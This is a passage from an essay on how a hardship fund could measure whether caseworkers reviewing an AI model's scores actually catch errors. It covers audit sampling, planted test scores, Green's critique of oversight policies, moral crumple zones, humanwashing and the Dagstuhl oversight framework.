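The fund doesn't know *e*, *d* or *f*. It can learn about them by picking files at random after review and having a second caseworker score them carefully without seeing the earlier scores. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* files is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 files and an error rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the second caseworker finds no errors in 300 files, the fund can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%.

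The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of files. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a paper on the side effects of treatments, calls this the "rule of three" and recommends it for samples of more than 30. It also warns readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effects. The fund's audit has the same problem. If the second caseworker notices only half of the errors, a clean audit puts the true rate below about 2%. If the second caseworker makes the same mistakes as the first, a clean audit gives no evidence about how common those mistakes are.

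A rate below 1% still allows for nearly 100 wrong decisions in 10,000, and they may all concern the same kind of applicant. Suppose one file in 50 is an unemotional account of violence. The audit will include about six of these, and finding no errors in six files is consistent with an error rate as high as 39% for files of that kind. If the fund is worried about such accounts, it has to sample more of them.

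A random audit is also a poor way to measure what share of mistakes reviewers catch. If 5% of the model's scores are wrong, an audit of 300 files will include about 15 mistakes. If the reviewer corrected six of them, the measured share is 40%, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%.

### Planting wrong scores

Exam boards in England test their markers with answers that already have an agreed mark. Ofqual, the exams regulator, explains in *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) that senior examiners choose some answers, give each a "definitive" mark and add them to examiners' ordinary work. These *seed items* typically make up about 5% of what an examiner marks. Examiners don't know which items are seeds and can't see the definitive marks. According to *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*, the seeds arrive at random intervals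 so that the boards can keep checking for problems throughout marking.

The fund would need a slightly different test, because its caseworkers see a score before they decide. It could take 100 closed files in which one fact settles the matter, such as savings that belonged to the partner, and attach the score the model would give if it misread that fact. It would then mix these files in with the week's work, without sending out any letters about them. If caseworkers corrected 40 of the 100, *d* would probably be between 30% and 50%. Giving the same files to other caseworkers without a score would show how many of the misses were due to the score.

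The planted mistakes have to resemble the model's real ones. A caseworker who spots a score of 1 on an obviously urgent case may still miss a joint account. If the fund plants too many mistakes, caseworkers will expect them and read more carefully than usual.

Asking reviewers how well they are doing does not reliably show whether they are catching errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some found evidence of a defect but misread it. Code is very different from a hardship statement, but a plausible mistake in scoring the statement is hidden in much the same way.

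Measuring *f* takes more files than one might expect. Suppose the fund also plants 300 right scores and caseworkers change nine of them to wrong ones. The observed rate is 3%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 5.6%. That range includes the 2.1% limit from the earlier example, so the fund still wouldn't know whether review was helping.

Rechecking only the scores that caseworkers changed would take less work, since these include every correction and every new mistake. Someone would rescore those files without knowing which score came from the model. In the table's first column, that means reading 485 files to find 200 improvements and 285 new mistakes. This would show whether review helps overall, but not how many mistakes caseworkers miss, so the fund would still need the planted mistakes.

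### When nobody agrees on the right score

All of this assumes that each file has a right score. Even exam boards, which have syllabuses and mark schemes, have trouble with that assumption. In its 2018 update to *Marking consistency metrics*, Ofqual estimated how likely a student was to receive the grade that the senior examiners' marks would give. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Ofqual maintains that marking is generally good and about as consistent as in other countries. It also notes that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, and that counting all of these would raise the probabilities somewhat. The 0.52 may therefore partly reflect reasonable disagreement about what mark an English answer deserves.

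A hardship statement leaves more room for disagreement. Suppose three experienced caseworkers read the flat statement with plenty of time and give it a 5, a 7 and a 9, all for sensible reasons. The model gave it a 5 and the reviewer raised that to an 8. The reviewer spoiled a correct score if the strictest caseworker is right, but improved a wrong one if the most generous caseworker is right. The same override counts towards *f* in one case and *d* in the other, so the fund can't calculate either until it decides whose judgement to treat as correct. That choice largely determines the result.

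Fairness is no easier to measure. Langer and colleagues point out that it has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once. They also worry that without testable standards, an organisation could later justify almost any form of oversight as the best available.

Some parts of the score have right answers, such as whether the savings belong to the applicant. The fund can therefore plant mistakes about savings and count how many its caseworkers catch. It has to rely on weaker evidence for parts that depend on how much the applicant has suffered or what a grant would make possible.

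The fund can test consistency by giving the same statement to four caseworkers, or to one caseworker twice, some months apart. Wide differences would mean the result depends on who reviews the file or when. But close agreement could come from a shared habit, such as taking four points off every flat statement.

The fund can also check a caseworker's reasons. A supervisor can see whether the cited facts are in the file and whether the same reason has the same effect in other cases. If a caseworker raises a score in March because the applicant can't safely use a joint account, but ignores an equally dangerous joint account in April, the stated reason probably didn't decide the March case.

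Successful appeals are useful because the fund has accepted that a result was wrong. But their number is hard to interpret, because it may rise if decisions get worse or if the fund displays its phone number more prominently.

For the item on suffering, the fund can promise a careful reading and an explanation that the applicant can challenge, but it has no basis for promising a more accurate score.

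### Green's case against oversight policies

Governments often promise more than a review step can guarantee. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised that officials kept their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches offers reliable protection, because most research has found that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

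Some of the guidance in the survey warned that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions count as solely automated. That encourages reviewers to override scores, whether or not the changes are improvements. In the earlier table, the reviewer who made the scores worse changed 485 of them and the one who improved them changed 295, so the worse reviewer would look more independent.

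Green's second charge is that oversight policies legitimise flawed tools. When critics say that an algorithm is inaccurate or ignores something important, officials can answer that a person makes the final decision, and keep using the tool. His best example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that isn't allowed to change any is useless. If the court didn't trust the score enough to let it affect sentences, it should have barred judges from considering it.

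Better reviewers wouldn't solve this problem, and Green thinks they could make it worse, because a tool that violates people's rights becomes harder to oppose once its individual decisions look well checked. In a milder case, a hardship fund with money for only one eligible applicant in ten would still refuse the other nine even if its caseworkers reviewed every score perfectly.

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it. The agency first asks whether governments should ban the use outright, as Green thinks they should ban police facial recognition. It then considers how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how well the algorithm has done in tests. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm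 can do most of the deciding. In other cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm may help them only if research shows a benefit.

Any agency that plans to rely on reviewers must also have evidence that they can do the job, from laboratory experiments first on ordinary people and then on the staff who would use the tool. The agency must then publish its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council has discussed it at a public meeting and voted.

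### Replies to Green

The evidence on reviewers is less bleak than Green suggests. In the later Colorado trial, children had fewer injuries when social workers could see a risk score. This counts against the general claim that people can't work well with algorithms, but it supports the demand for evidence, since nobody would have known about the benefit without a trial. A laboratory experiment can't measure injuries to children, though, so an agency that must prove a benefit before using a tool may never get the chance to find one. Green's proposal would work better if it explicitly allowed small randomised trials.

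Green's default, that agencies keep using people alone when the evidence is unclear, is also open to question, because nobody requires the existing human process to pass the same tests. The US asylum judges who granted 5% and 88% of similar claims would probably have failed them. Green notes that agencies can limit officials' discretion in other ways, but if the fund has to test its model, it still has good reason to test how its caseworkers decide without it.

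Public approval may not protect the people with the most at stake. Few voters have applied to a hardship fund, and many might prefer a cheap system to a careful one. Green accepts that the problem of robust public participation remains unsolved. The testing is also expensive, as Langer and colleagues say of empirical tests of oversight in general. A government department could afford it, but a charity with three caseworkers probably couldn't, unless several funds used the same system and shared the cost.

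Applicants may also be owed a human reader regardless of the error rate. This is a good reason to have a person read applications, but it does not justify an organisation in also advertising that reading as protection against mistakes.

### Who takes the blame

When a reviewed decision goes wrong, the reviewer's name is on it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems often get the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

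In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. Misleading instruments in the control room led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the trouble had started with a clogged filter and managers had ignored earlier filter problems. Elish agrees that the operators made mistakes, but argues that the people who designed the control room and put off the repairs received much less attention.

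Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, explains how rules can produce this result. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot enough time to take over. No certification covered how well pilots and autopilot worked together, so when their coordination broke down, only the pilots could count as having failed. A hardship fund would produce the same result if it tested its model for accuracy, named the caseworker as the safeguard and never tested the two together. Every wrong refusal would then count as the caseworker's failure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives an example in which a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines and a nurse is blamed for not catching it.

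Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the fault and that investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. A caseworker is easier to blame, because the evidence they missed is usually in the file.

Elish's argument rests on a few famous accidents, but an experiment gives it some indirect support. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where AI had contributed to some harm, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. At first, 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI. They then learned that the AI couldn't legally be at fault and had to divide the blame again among the victim, the AI's user and the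 company that deployed it. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where people had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The users in these stories were not reviewers, so the study doesn't test Elish's idea directly. It does suggest that an applicant could get some of the blame too, perhaps for not explaining themselves better.

Limiting what reviewers can do may not make them hold anyone else more responsible. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, an AI system left each of the 274 participants with six, four, two or one of the six possible actions. Participants with fewer options did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible. If the fund restricts what its caseworkers may change, it should therefore state in writing who is responsible for everything else.

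None of this excuses a caseworker who had an hour and a working phone and still skimmed the file. But if an inquiry asks only whether the caseworker missed something, it will nearly always find that they did. It should also ask how many files they had that day, what the screen displayed, and who was responsible for those decisions.

### Humanwashing

Some organisations mention a human reviewer mainly because it sounds reassuring. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They object in particular to the phrase "human in the loop". The phrase fits a remotely controlled robot, where sensors report what is happening, the operator responds, and the sensors report the result. A scoring system usually has no such loop, because no information comes back after the refusal letter goes out.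 The phrase also confuses being informed with being in control, since someone who is "kept in the loop" about a project may have no say in it.

When an organisation says it has a human in the loop, Wilson and colleagues recommend asking whether that person helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions. If the person takes part in decisions, the next questions are what effect they have and whether anyone has produced evidence of it. If the person has no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing.

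These are good questions, but the last test is a little hasty. A reviewer may have no evident effect because nobody has looked for one, or because there is no agreed correct score to compare with. The fund in this example could fairly say that a caseworker reads every refused statement, as long as that is true and the fund claims nothing about accuracy. It could also create a real feedback loop by using what it learns about refused applicants to change the rubric.

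### The Dagstuhl framework

A more constructive proposal came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system, and judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A signature on every file would not be enough to meet that standard. The least demanding form of success is for a person to take over when the system fails. Catching its errors is harder, and the hardest is for people and AI to do better together than either would alone.

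The framework divides oversight into layers. *Real-time oversight* deals with single results, as when a caseworker corrects a score. *Systemic oversight* looks for patterns across many results and changes the system, and *compliance oversight* enforces laws and contracts. People in one layer need a way to alert the others, because a caseworker who notices that the model keeps scoring flat statements low can correct their own files but needs somebody else to fix the model.

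The researchers turned this into a form for organisations to fill in and tried it on four uses of AI. In the hiring example, a system trained on 1,000 earlier applicants transcribes recorded interviews and scores each person from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. The hiring manager gets a warning about bad audio and can ignore the score. A technician compares scores across groups, and compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is unfair. Filling in the form showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

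The exercise is evidence that the form can expose gaps in a plan, but nobody measured whether fewer applicants suffer discrimination as a result. According to the completed form, problems may go unnoticed because there are many applicants and little time, and the hiring manager who is supposed to notice them is also responsible for filling the job quickly. Writing this down is useful only if someone then gives the manager more time or fewer applicants.

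Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so. They don't say what an organisation should do when meaningful oversight isn't possible. Green argues that in that case a government agency shouldn't use the algorithm for the decision unless it can show that the algorithm is reliable and the decision needs little human judgement.
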